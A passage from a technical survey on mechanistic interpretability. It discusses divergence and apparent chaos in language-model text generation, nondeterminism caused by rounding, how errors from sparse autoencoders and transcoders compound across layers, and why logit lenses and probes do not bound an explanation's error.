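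In about 90 percent of pairs, the two runs began by generating the same tokens. The difference between their hidden states stayed small and sometimes shrank, which makes the fitted exponent negative. Then one token changed, and the runs quickly reached their maximum separation. An exponential curve fits this pattern poorly, so Jaca and colleagues also use the first-divergence time, the number of tokens generated before the two runs first differ.

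The architecture helps explain the poor fit. As long as two runs generate the same tokens, each generated token enters both runs as the same vector. The only difference is in the prompt, and it affects later tokens through attention. Attention in each layer uses the output of the layer below, so every path from the prompt to the newest prediction passes through the model's 28 layers once. The difference therefore has 28 opportunities to grow, whether the text is 10 or 1,000 tokens long. Growth can compound from token to token only after a generated token differs between the runs, and by then the difference is no longer small.

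In another experiment that supports this account, Jaca and colleagues let each token attend only to the most recent tokens. The texts diverged almost at once with very short windows and later with long ones. With intermediate windows they never diverged, because both runs produced the same tokens until the disturbed prompt had dropped out of the window. Jaca and colleagues conclude that attention carries chaotic growth forward. Attention clearly carries the disturbance forward, but in a chaotic system the difference would have kept growing after the disturbed prompt was gone.

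### Divergence from rounding alone

Generated texts also diverge without any deliberate disturbance. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains that the order in which a server adds numbers depends on how many requests it processes together, so the same prompt can produce different texts at busy and quiet times. He asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with greedy decoding, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

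Several groups have measured how common this is. Yuan and colleagues varied the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Khan and R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, compared ordinary generation with speculative decoding, in which a model checks several guessed tokens in one pass. Du and colleagues compared BF16 and FP16, two 16-bit number formats that round differently. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, trained a model to widen the gap between its two highest-scoring tokens. The table gives one main result from each study.

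| Study | What differed between runs | Texts that diverged | Remedy | Texts that diverged with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Server load | 80 versions in 1,000 runs | Adding numbers in a fixed order | None |
| Yuan and colleagues | GPUs and batch size | Over 90% | 32-bit arithmetic | 2.2% |
| Khan and R | Tokens per pass | 60% | Recomputing near-ties and the stored vectors they depend on | None |
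| Du and colleagues | BF16 or FP16 | 59% | 32-bit scores at near-ties | 37% |
| Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty | Batch size | 53.8% | Training for wider gaps | 38.1% |

The rates aren't comparable, because the models, tasks and text lengths differ. The remedies also have drawbacks. In He's speed test, fixed-order addition raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this method to SGLang, a system for serving language models. Khan and R's remedy needed about seven passes per token instead of one, and training for wider gaps lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

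Near-ties account for most of these divergences. In all 296 first divergences that Khan and R examined, the gap between the two best scores was at most 0.375, compared with a median of 3.12 over all positions. Science questions diverged more often than grade-school maths problems, and near-ties were also almost twice as common in them.

Du and colleagues measured how much rounding error had built up by the last layer of TinyLlama, which has 22 layers. The error was slightly smaller for prompts whose texts diverged (1.02) than for prompts whose texts agreed (1.14). However, the average gap between the two highest-scoring tokens was much smaller for the diverging prompts, at 0.04 compared with 5.7. In this experiment, the amount of error from the layers did not determine which texts diverged.

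This may not hold for explanation errors, which are usually much larger than rounding errors. When Du and colleagues used coarse 8-bit arithmetic throughout one version of the network, computing the final scores more precisely raised agreement by only 1 percentage point, because the hidden states had already drifted too far apart.

### Whether to call it chaos

Jaca and colleagues call the behaviour chaotic because nearby runs separate while staying within a limited region. They also find that the hidden states revisit earlier regions in patterns resembling those of the Lorenz system, and that the hidden states' paths appear to have a fractal structure. But they acknowledge that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the Lyapunov exponent. Farid lists the exponent for generated text as unmeasured.

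One way to tell exponential growth from near-ties is to make the initial error smaller. If errors grew by 5 percent per token, halving the error would delay divergence by about 14 tokens. Near-ties predict a much longer delay. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives the chance that a small random disturbance changes a token, which is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|$$

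Here $\rho$ is the density of gaps near zero and $\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|$ is the average change in the gap. Suppose 8 percent of positions have a gap below 0.25, which makes $\rho$ about 0.32, and rounding changes the gap by 0.05 on average. Then 0.8 percent of tokens change, and half of all texts diverge within about 86 tokens. Halving the rounding error doubles that to about 173 tokens.

The results with 32-bit arithmetic count against steady exponential growth. A 32-bit number is 65,536 times as precise as a BF16 number. If errors grew by just 1 percent per token, a 32-bit rounding error would grow to the size of a BF16 one after about 1,100 tokens. The reasoning model that Yuan and colleagues tested can write answers of many thousands of tokens, so a large share of its 32-bit answers should still have diverged, but only 2.2 percent did.

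The near-tie formula doesn't fit perfectly either. In Khan and R's experiment, about 0.7 percent of the texts that still agreed diverged at each new token. At that rate, the expected number of divergences in a 4,000-token answer would be about 28 in BF16. If the rate were proportional to rounding error, the number would fall to about 0.0004 in 32-bit arithmetic. About one answer in 2,300 would then diverge, whereas Yuan and colleagues found one in 45. The two experiments used different models and set-ups, but the discrepancy is large enough that something besides simple proportionality is probably involved.

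The timing of divergences also fits near-ties better than exponential growth from a tiny error, which should produce few early divergences and many later ones. Khan and R found only a modest rise in the rate: 32 percent of texts had diverged by token 64, and 41 percent of the rest diverged over the next 64 tokens. When they held the text fixed, a token's position predicted no better than chance whether rounding would change the model's choice.

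A language model can nevertheless be chaotic in the strict sense if it doesn't have to choose a token. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* studies a loop that feeds back the average of all token vectors, weighted by their probabilities. This makes the loop smooth, and its derivative is

$$\frac{1}{T}\,\Sigma_p\,J$$

where $J$ is the network's Jacobian, $T$ is the temperature, which controls how strongly the probabilities favour the best token, and $\Sigma_p$ is the covariance of the token vectors under those probabilities. If only two tokens compete, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, then $\Sigma_p/T$ is proportional to $p(1-p)/T$. At a temperature of 0.1, that factor is 2.5 at an exact tie and about 0.0005 when the scores differ by 1.

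As the temperature approaches zero, the loop becomes greedy decoding. The factor then approaches zero wherever one token is the most likely, and grows without limit where the top tokens tie. A single average growth rate therefore describes greedy decoding badly, since its sensitivity is extreme at ties and zero everywhere else.

At higher temperatures, the smooth loop is chaotic for some settings and periodic for others, in models of up to 72 billion parameters. In the smallest model, changing only how requests were grouped altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 periodic ones. The loop has a fixed prompt and feeds back one vector at a time, so these results don't show that ordinary text generation is chaotic. It is more accurate to say that ordinary greedy generation is sensitive to small changes when the top tokens have nearly equal scores.

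### Explaining a step and forecasting a text

Measurements of error growth across layers concern a single pass through the network. They help show whether an explanation can get one next-token prediction right, but forecasting a long answer requires getting every token right. If an explanation picks the model's token 99 percent of the time, with independent mistakes, it will reproduce a whole 128-token answer 28 percent of the time and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts, even if errors don't grow at all. By the same reasoning, a model whose text changes from run to run may still have layers that can be fully explained.

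A defender of interpretability can reply that explaining text doesn't require forecasting it. Once the model has written an answer, we can feed that answer to both the model and the explanation and compare their predictions at each position. An early mistake then can't change the text that later predictions are based on. Similarly, someone with a film of a pinball game can explain every bounce even if they couldn't have predicted the game.

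Khan and R found that speculative decoding changed 60 percent of freely generated texts, but when they supplied the same text to both methods, the preferred token differed at only 37 of 5,253 positions, or 0.7 percent. When two options are almost equal, we may be unable to explain why the model wrote "Queens" and not "New York City", but we can correctly say that rounding decided between them.

Correcting the text doesn't correct the vectors that a model stores from earlier tokens and reads through attention when it predicts the next one. Khan and R recomputed predictions in the ordinary way exactly where speculative decoding had changed the token, but kept the stored vectors from the speculative passes. Of 100 texts, 49 still differed from the originals. An explanation of one prediction therefore also has to get the relevant computations at earlier positions right, although errors in those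 computations still pass through only a limited number of layers.

The reply works for questions about text that already exists. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether an AI agent will do something dangerous during a long task, because there is no text yet to explain. That person can generate many possible continuations and explain each one, but the sample may not include a rare and dangerous one.

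Forecasts of general behaviour may still succeed when forecasts of exact wording fail. When Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write programs in both 16-bit formats, only 26.2 percent of the texts were identical, but the programs passed or failed the same tests on 97.6 percent of the problems. Maths answers were less consistent. Changing the format switched 19 percent of the problems between right and wrong, although overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 27 and 28 percent. The overall score would therefore be easier to forecast than the individual answers.

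## Replacing parts of a model with their explanations

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the disturbance, such as random noise, a deleted layer or a push towards another text's activations. A more direct test uses the errors in real explanations. Researchers replace one or more components with interpretable approximations, run the altered model on ordinary text and compare its predictions with the original's. If these errors grow exponentially from layer to layer, replacing many layers should ruin the predictions even when every approximation is good.

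The usual measure of damage is the increase in the model's loss. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Raising the loss by 0.1 therefore multiplies perplexity by about 1.1, and raising it by 1 multiplies perplexity by about 2.7.

In this test, an SAE overwrites the residual stream at one layer with its rebuilt copy. A transcoder leaves the stream alone and replaces an MLP. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives its formula as

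$$TC(h) = D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b) + c$$

where $h$ is the input that the MLP would have received. Each row of $U$ detects one feature, and the matching column of $D$ is the vector which that feature adds to the stream. A cross-layer transcoder works similarly, but a feature that it detects at one layer can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs.

### The error from one layer

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 small. Replacing the residual stream at layer 6 with an ordinary SAE's reconstruction, which used about 69 active features per token, raised the model's loss on their test text by 0.145 from 3.139, a 16 percent increase in perplexity.

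It is hard to tell from such a number whether an explanation is good. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a more intuitive scale. It finds the point in training when the original model had the same loss, and reports the share of training compute used by then. The paper cites a result for GPT-4, where inserting an SAE with 16 million features at a single layer raised the loss to its level after 10 percent of training compute. So an explanation of just one layer can make the model much worse, even without errors from explanations of other layers. Later layers may still have enlarged that one error, because loss is measured at the output.

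*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) trains transcoders for a chess model's MLPs and sparse modules called Lorsas for its attention layers, and reports the error each one introduces. In every module, the average error was less than 0.3 times as long as the average output. Errors near that limit would matter even if later layers didn't amplify them. Suppose each of 48 layers adds an update a fifth as long as the stream, and each explanation is off by 30 percent. Every layer then contributes an error of 6 percent of the stream's length. If those errors point in random directions and nothing amplifies them, they add up to 42 percent of the stream's length.

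Real explanation errors don't point in random directions. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, credit Wes Gurnee with finding in 2024 that SAE errors do more harm than random noise of the same length. Based on experiments with GPT-2, Lee and Heimersheim attribute most of that gap to the use of random noise as the comparison. Estimates of error growth based on such noise will therefore probably be too low.

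Engels and colleagues then tested whether a linear map could predict an SAE's error vector from the activation being reconstructed, using models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. Depending on the SAE, the map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the error's variance. The size of the error was even more predictable, and larger SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did. An average loss can therefore look acceptable even when the explanation consistently fails in particular contexts.

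Making SAEs larger may not solve this. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the part of the error that the linear map could predict shrank as the SAEs grew, but the rest stayed roughly constant if the number of active features didn't change. Both parts raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size.

### Good predictions from the wrong activations

An ordinary SAE learns to copy the stream as closely as possible. Braun and colleagues also trained an end-to-end SAE to keep the model's final predictions the same, even if its copy of the stream is inaccurate. A third version learns to preserve both the predictions and the activations in later layers. The table compares three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that do similar damage to the output.

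| Training target | Active features per token | Loss increase | Error in later activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stream at layer 6 | 69.4 | 0.145 | Lowest, with the third version |
| The final predictions | 27.5 | 0.144 | Much larger |
| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 0.125 | Nearly the same as the ordinary SAE's by the later layers |

The end-to-end SAE needs less than half as many features for the same loss, but the activations after it drift much further from the original model's. Someone who looked only at those activations might think the network was amplifying an error, even though its predictions look normal.

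The extra error may lie in directions that the later layers ignore, in which case it doesn't matter much. Or the altered model may reach the same predictions by a different computation, in which case the explanation describes something the original doesn't do. Braun and colleagues introduced the third version because of this possibility. That version used about nine more features per token and removed most of the drift in later layers, so most of the drift wasn't necessary for good predictions.

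A less accurate replacement for an MLP can also change the model's predictions less. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) keeps only some of the neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and applies one trained linear map to their outputs. The resulting model's predictions are closer to the original's than those of a model with transcoders, even though the pruned MLPs reproduce the original MLPs' outputs much less accurately. Some of what a transcoder captures evidently has little effect on the model's predictions.

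A simple correction can remove a good part of the harm. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) adds a small linear map or a tiny network after a finished SAE and trains it to lower the loss. Either addition achieved about 60 percent of the improvement from retraining the SAE itself. A fixed correction like this wouldn't work on random errors, so the result fits the finding by Engels and colleagues that the errors are partly systematic.

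### Several layers at once

When explanations replace several layers, each explanation can receive activations from either the original model or the altered model, whose activations already contain errors from the explanations at earlier layers. Testing whether the explanations work in sequence requires using the altered model's activations.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared these set-ups in a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They first trained a transcoder for each MLP separately. Replacing one MLP raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 on average, depending on how many features the transcoder could use. Replacing all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. If the increases from single replacements simply added up, replacing all four would raise the loss by 0.52 to 0.76. The actual increase is 8 to 30 percent higher, so the errors amplify each other only a little.

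They then trained all four transcoders together to preserve the model's predictions. On original inputs, the best set raised the loss by only 0.18. But when transcoders trained this way ran on the altered model's activations, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5, which multiplies perplexity by at least 18. This larger increase is not necessarily evidence of chaos.

The reverse experiment shows why it isn't. Transcoders trained on the altered model's activations raised the loss by as little as 0.32 on such activations, but by 1.6 to 2.2 on the original ones. The original activations contained no errors to amplify, yet the transcoders still failed on them. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, so each one worked only with the particular errors it had met in training.

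A good multi-layer result is weaker evidence for the explanations if researchers trained the parts of the replacement model together, because errors in one part can cancel errors in another. Separately trained parts give a fairer test of error growth.

Bushnaq and colleagues' own method, adversarial parameter decomposition, avoids most of this problem. It splits the model's weight matrices into simple pieces and runs the original network with only the pieces each input needs. The loss increase stayed between about 0.32 and 0.42 whether they replaced one MLP or all four, and whichever inputs they used. Taken at face value, this means that replacing one MLP already causes most of the loss increase.

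Switching the pieces that the method marks as unnecessary back on should make no difference, but some combinations of them do. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the most damaging combination. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. The worst case is far worse than the average, though they don't think complete robustness to such a search is desirable.

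### Correcting for earlier replacements

In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tried to make SAEs at different layers work together better. Much of the stream at one layer can be predicted from the stream a few layers earlier, so ordinary SAEs at the two layers use much of their capacity to encode the same information. For each pair of neighbouring selected layers, ReSAE fits a matrix $A$ and a constant $c$ that predict the later stream from the earlier one, then trains the later SAE only on the part this prediction misses.

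When the altered model runs, the later SAE receives

$$u = \tilde h_m - \left(A\hat h_{m-1} + c\right)$$

and the method writes back

$$\hat h_m = A\hat h_{m-1} + c + \mathrm{SAE}(u)$$

Here $\tilde h_m$ is the vector that arrives at the later layer, and $\hat h_{m-1}$ is the copy that the method wrote at the earlier one. The formulas leave out a rescaling step. If the earlier copy contains an error $E$ and the layers in between behave like the fitted map, the arriving vector is off by $AE$. The subtraction removes $AE$, so the later SAE gets the kind of input it was trained on. The second formula then adds $AE$ back.

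So the correction reduces the new error at a layer by keeping the old error from making that layer's explanation less accurate, but the old error still travels up the network. In the recursion from the section on error propagation, the correction makes $r_\ell$ smaller and doesn't change $(I + J_\ell)E_\ell$.

Poduval and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, by replacing the stream at four, five or seven layers between layer 2 and layer 26. With ordinary SAEs, the loss rose by 1.59 to 2.37, depending on the set of layers. ReSAEs roughly halved the increase, to between 0.74 and 1.09, but they still at least doubled perplexity, even though most of the model's layers were left untouched.

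They replaced four layers in Pythia-1.4B and varied the number of active features. ReSAEs did better with 160 or 320 active features per layer, while ordinary SAEs did better with very few. Ordinary SAEs copied the stream more accurately at every setting, explaining 82 to 90 percent of its variance compared with 78 to 86 percent for ReSAEs, so here too the more accurate copy often did more harm.

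Compounding shows up most clearly when the same ReSAEs receive clean inputs. In Gemma, the loss then rose by only 0.026 to 0.058, while running them on the altered model's own activations did at least 12 times as much damage. Causes other than amplification by the network could account for this difference. An SAE that receives a clean vector overwrites the stream, removing nearly all the error from earlier layers, so the clean figure includes little accumulated error. Also, as in the layer-removal experiments, errors that point the same way do more damage together than separately. Seven equal errors would do about 49 times the damage of one, even without amplification.

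In the Pythia experiments with ordinary SAEs, replacing four layers together did much less damage than the sum of the four separate replacements, especially when few features were active. The likely reason is that the losses overlap. If the SAE at layer 6 drops some information, the SAE at layer 12 can't lose it again. With ReSAEs and 80 or more active features, the joint damage came closer to the sum. Poduval and colleagues count this in favour of ReSAEs because it makes the joint effect easier to predict.

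### Replacing every MLP

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* goes further and replaces all the MLPs in an 18-layer research model with a cross-layer transcoder. The largest version had 10 million features. To leave out easy tokens, the researchers tested it on those that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. The replacement model's top token matched the original's on 50 percent of them.

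Matching the original model's top token half the time is poor for an explanation of the whole model, but a small error in each layer is enough to produce that result. The model has 17 MLPs, because its first layer lacks one. If each replacement independently preserved the top token 96 percent of the time, all 17 together would preserve it 50 percent of the time, even if no error grew in later layers. The figure also depends on which tokens are tested. Easier tokens would presumably give a better match, while tokens that the original gets wrong might give a much worse one, as they did for the circuits that Zhang and Geng examined.

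Cross-layer transcoders matched the original model more often than separate transcoders for each layer did, and the match improved with the number of features. One advantage is that a cross-layer feature can reach a late MLP directly, which leaves fewer steps over which errors can build up. In graphs of the model's computation, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

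The shortcut can also misrepresent the model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version showed Copenhagen features activating one another through a chain of seven steps, while the cross-layer version compressed the chain into features at layer 1. If the original model builds up its answer in stages, the cross-layer transcoder gives the right answer but leaves out the stages. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) refines the design by choosing the active features from all layers at once, so some layers can use more than others. That might reduce the error at layers that need many features, but it keeps the same shortcuts.

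### Exact on one prompt

To study a particular prompt, the researchers remove the errors by force. They run the original model and record, at every layer and token, the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's version:

$$\varepsilon^\ell = y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$$

They then add each $\varepsilon^\ell$ back as a constant and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators. On that prompt, every activation and output score of this local replacement model exactly matches the original model's.

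Each added constant appears in the graph as an error node, which has no inputs and so is left unexplained. In one representative example, about 61 percent of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt through a cross-layer transcoder's features, and the rest began at error nodes. With per-layer transcoders, only 37 percent traced back to the prompt. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model had refused. An explanation this incomplete at single layers can fail even without chaos.

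An exact match on one prompt is also no evidence that the explanation is right, because the constants would make any transcoder match exactly, however bad. Testing the explanation requires changing something and checking whether the local replacement model responds as the original does. *Circuit Tracing* reports such tests for the 18-layer model. The researchers changed a feature or pushed the stream in some direction, then compared the two models' responses at each later layer.

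One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These numbers are consistent with a predicted response that had about the right size but a somewhat wrong direction, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of exactly 0.4. The mismatch was already about 63 percent as long as the response itself, so a large part of the problem exists after a single layer.

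The match in direction got gradually worse over further layers, which need not involve amplification either. If every layer turned the predicted response away from the true one by the same angle, each time in a new direction, the cosine between them would fall to 0.33 after five layers even though every vector kept its length.

The match in size is more worrying. The researchers say compounding errors could affect it catastrophically, and the match was worse with larger dictionaries of features. Of the results in these experiments, this is the closest to the growth that the sceptic predicts. But the researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. Suppose that normalisation in the original model shrinks a response by 10 percent at each layer, and that the local replacement model, with its fixed divisors, doesn't. After ten layers, the predicted response would be 2.9 times too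 large. The error would grow exponentially because of a simplification in the explanation, not because the network is chaotic.

Freezing attention may have the opposite effect on the comparison. The researchers froze it in both models, so a disturbance couldn't change which tokens a position attended to. Jaca and colleagues identified such changes as one way attention amplifies errors, and the comparison can't detect them.

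The method has worked better in practice than one would expect from these numbers. Across 20 prompts, the influence that the graphs predicted one feature would have on a later one had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature. Most interventions also changed the output in the direction the researchers expected. But they often had to push features well beyond their normal range to see an effect, which suggests that the features capture only part of the mechanism. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that such graphs describe the transcoder, and describe the model only as far as the two agree. Nobody uses a bound on the difference between the two to bound the error in the graph.

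### Linear, saturating or exponential

The table sets out which simple curve comes closest to each set of results. These are judgements by eye, from very few points.

| Experiment | What changed | What happened | Closest curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues, separately trained transcoders | 1 or 4 layers replaced | Damage rose 4.3 to 5.2 times | Linear or slightly steeper |
| Poduval and colleagues, ordinary SAEs in Pythia | 1 or 4 layers replaced | Joint damage well below the sum | Saturating |
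| Poduval and colleagues, both kinds of SAE in Gemma | 4, 5 or 7 layers replaced | Damage differed by a factor of at most 1.5 | Saturating |
| *Circuit Tracing*, direction of a response | Layers after the change | Gradual loss of similarity | Too few figures to tell |
| *Circuit Tracing*, size of a response | Layers after the change | Mismatch can become catastrophic | Possibly exponential |

If the damage to Gemma were proportional to the number of layers replaced, it would have risen by a factor of 1.75 between four layers and seven. However, the seven layers cover the same stretch of the network as the four, so this experiment varied how many errors entered the stream but not how far the earliest one travelled.

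The lower figures from Bushnaq and colleagues, 0.13 for one layer and 0.56 for four, are too few to show whether growth is linear or exponential. A straight line through them gives 1.1 for eight layers, and an exponential curve gives 3.9. Their model has only four layers, so no measurement on it can decide between the two.

Even with more data points of the same kind, finding that the damage is additive wouldn't rule out exponential growth across depth. Suppose a network has four layers, each of which doubles any error it receives, and each layer's explanation adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction. By the output, the error from the first layer has grown to 0.08, and those from the other three are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. Replacing all four layers together gives an error of 0.15, which is exactly the sum of the errors from replacing each one separately.

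The order in which layers are replaced also changes the curve. In the same network, replacing layers from the top down gives total errors of 0.01, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.15, which looks exponential, while replacing them from the bottom up gives 0.08, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.15, which looks like saturation. The doubling shows up when layers are compared individually, because an error at the first layer adds eight times as much to the output error as one of the same initial size at the last layer. To measure growth, researchers would have to replace one layer at a time, at many depths, and divide the error at the output by the error that the explanation introduced. An average over layers, like the single-layer figures from Bushnaq and colleagues, doesn't show how this ratio changes with depth.

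The 50 percent match in *Circuit Tracing* puts a rough limit on how fast errors grow. Suppose that each of the 17 replacements adds an error 5 percent as large as the stream. If errors grew by 50 percent per layer, the first one would be larger than the stream after eight layers, and the replacement model would hardly ever match the original's top token. If errors pointed in random directions and grew by 5 percent per layer, their total at the top would be about 32 percent of the stream, compared with 21 percent if they didn't grow at all. A replacement model could plausibly match half of the original's top tokens with either total. The result is therefore evidence against explosive growth in this model, but it is consistent with both slow exponential growth and none.

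## Why a readable prediction does not bound the error of an explanation

Checking that an explanation matches a readable prediction is less work than running the explanation in place of the model, but it doesn't show that the explanation's remaining error is harmless. Even if a lens already gives the final prediction at layer 20, the model may not be nearly finished by then. An explanation that gives the same prediction at that layer may still contain a small error that matters a lot. This can happen even in a network whose residual stream holds only two numbers.

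### A two-number counterexample

The two numbers are $a$ and $b$, and the vocabulary is "yes" and "no". The unembedding uses only $a$, giving "yes" a score of $a$ and "no" a score of 0. The stream starts at $(a, b) = (2, 0.01)$. Each of six layers triples $b$ and leaves $a$ unchanged, and then a last step subtracts $b$ from $a$. The example omits normalisation to keep the arithmetic simple.

| After | $a$ | $b$ | Update relative to the stream | Logit lens, probability of "yes" |
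|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0.01 | | 88% |
| Layer 1 | 2 | 0.03 | 1% | 88% |
| Layer 2 | 2 | 0.09 | 3% | 88% |
| Layer 3 | 2 | 0.27 | 9% | 88% |
| Layer 4 | 2 | 0.81 | 27% | 88% |
| Layer 5 | 2 | 2.43 | 75% | 88% |
| Layer 6 | 2 | 7.29 | 154% | 88% |
| Last step | −5.29 | 7.29 | 96% | 0.5% |

Suppose an explanation leaves out $b$. Its initial error is half a percent of the stream's length. The logit lens gives identical readings for the model and the explanation up to layer 6, but then the model's output is "no" and the explanation's is "yes". The first three layers are near-identity, yet they enlarge $b$ as fast as the later ones do.

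The final prediction wasn't readable in this run, because the lens gave "yes" and the model answered "no". But a small error can reverse an explanation's answer even when the final prediction is readable at every depth, as we can show by swapping the roles. Suppose the model's stream starts at $(2, 0)$, so that "yes" is readable from the start and is also the final answer. If the explanation wrongly sets $b$ to 0.01, an error of half a percent, its readings match the model's through all six layers, but its final answer is "no".

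A tuned lens could detect the problem in this network. The final value of $a$ is its starting value minus $729b$. A single matrix can compute this, so a tuned lens trained on texts with different values of $b$ would give the right answer from the start of the network.

A small nonlinear change would hide the problem again. Suppose $b$ is 0 on most texts, but is either 0.01 or −0.01 on one text in a thousand. Suppose also that a third coordinate $c$ is 1 or −1, equally often and regardless of $b$, and that the last step subtracts $c \times b$, a kind of multiplication that attention routinely performs. The effect of $b$ now changes sign with $c$ and averages to zero over the texts, so a tuned lens can do no better than predict 88 percent "yes" every time. On one text in 2,000, the model answers "no" with 99.5 percent probability, yet the lens's average KL divergence from the final prediction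 is only about 0.0016 bits.

### Same readings, different responses to an error

Suppose a lens gives 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 for a token's score at successive depths of a four-layer network. At least three rules could produce these readings. In the table, $\ell$ is the layer number, from 0 to 3.

| What layer $\ell$ adds to the score $a$ | Readings | What an error of 0.01 at the start becomes |
|---|---|---|
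| $0.5$ | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 0.01 |
| $(2-a)/(4-\ell)$ | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 0 |
| $0.5 + 2(a - 0.5\,\ell)$ | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 0.81 |

The readings from an undisturbed run are the same whether the network preserves the error, removes it completely or triples it at every layer. In all three cases, they look like gradual refinement. Telling the cases apart requires changing $a$ and observing the effect.

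*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs from one that also matches its intermediate activations at each layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that only the second kind is faithful to how the model works. Matching the activations is a much stricter standard than matching a prediction, but all three rules in the table would meet it on this run. The standard can distinguish the rules only if the test data include runs in which something pushes $a$ off its usual path.

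Matching a network's output on every possible input doesn't identify its mechanism either. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy network with two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six internal nodes. The output always equals $x_2$. One node computes $x_2$ directly, so a circuit with only that node is always right. But a circuit with two other nodes is also always right, because one holds $x_1$, the other holds whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, and combining them recovers $x_2$.

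Trained networks also solve the same task in different ways. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) discusses networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Depending on how it uses attention, such a network may learn either of two algorithms, called "clock" and "pizza". The paper also criticises earlier work for describing a formula without enough evidence that the networks follow it rather than another.

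### Information that the model doesn't use

A tuned lens is a kind of probe, a small model that predicts something from a network's activations. Probes can succeed for reasons that have little to do with how the network works. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, matching the number of parts of speech they used. They trained probes to predict these labels from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

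A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3 percent of the real parts of speech right, but it also got 92.8 percent of the random labels right, so its high score on the real task is weak evidence about what ELMo computes. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task but only 71.2 percent on the random labels. This counts in favour of the tuned lens, which is also linear, though 71.2 percent is still a lot of memorising.

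Researchers still use controls to check what a probe has learned. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict success or failure from a hidden state. A probe could do this fairly well just by detecting the state's position in the text, because success rates differ by position. As a control, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better than their controls, so they had learned more than position.

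A model may not use information that is clearly present in its activations to make its prediction. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) by erasing information from the final activations of BERT, a model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear classifier to detect a property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until no linear classifier could noticeably beat guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether BERT could still predict words. Before any erasing, it predicted about 94 percent correctly.

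| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasing | Accuracy from guessing | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

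A probe easily finds the start of a phrase, but erasing this information did not harm BERT's word predictions. It would therefore be wrong to explain those predictions by saying that BERT's last step uses phrase boundaries to choose a word, however well a probe could read them.

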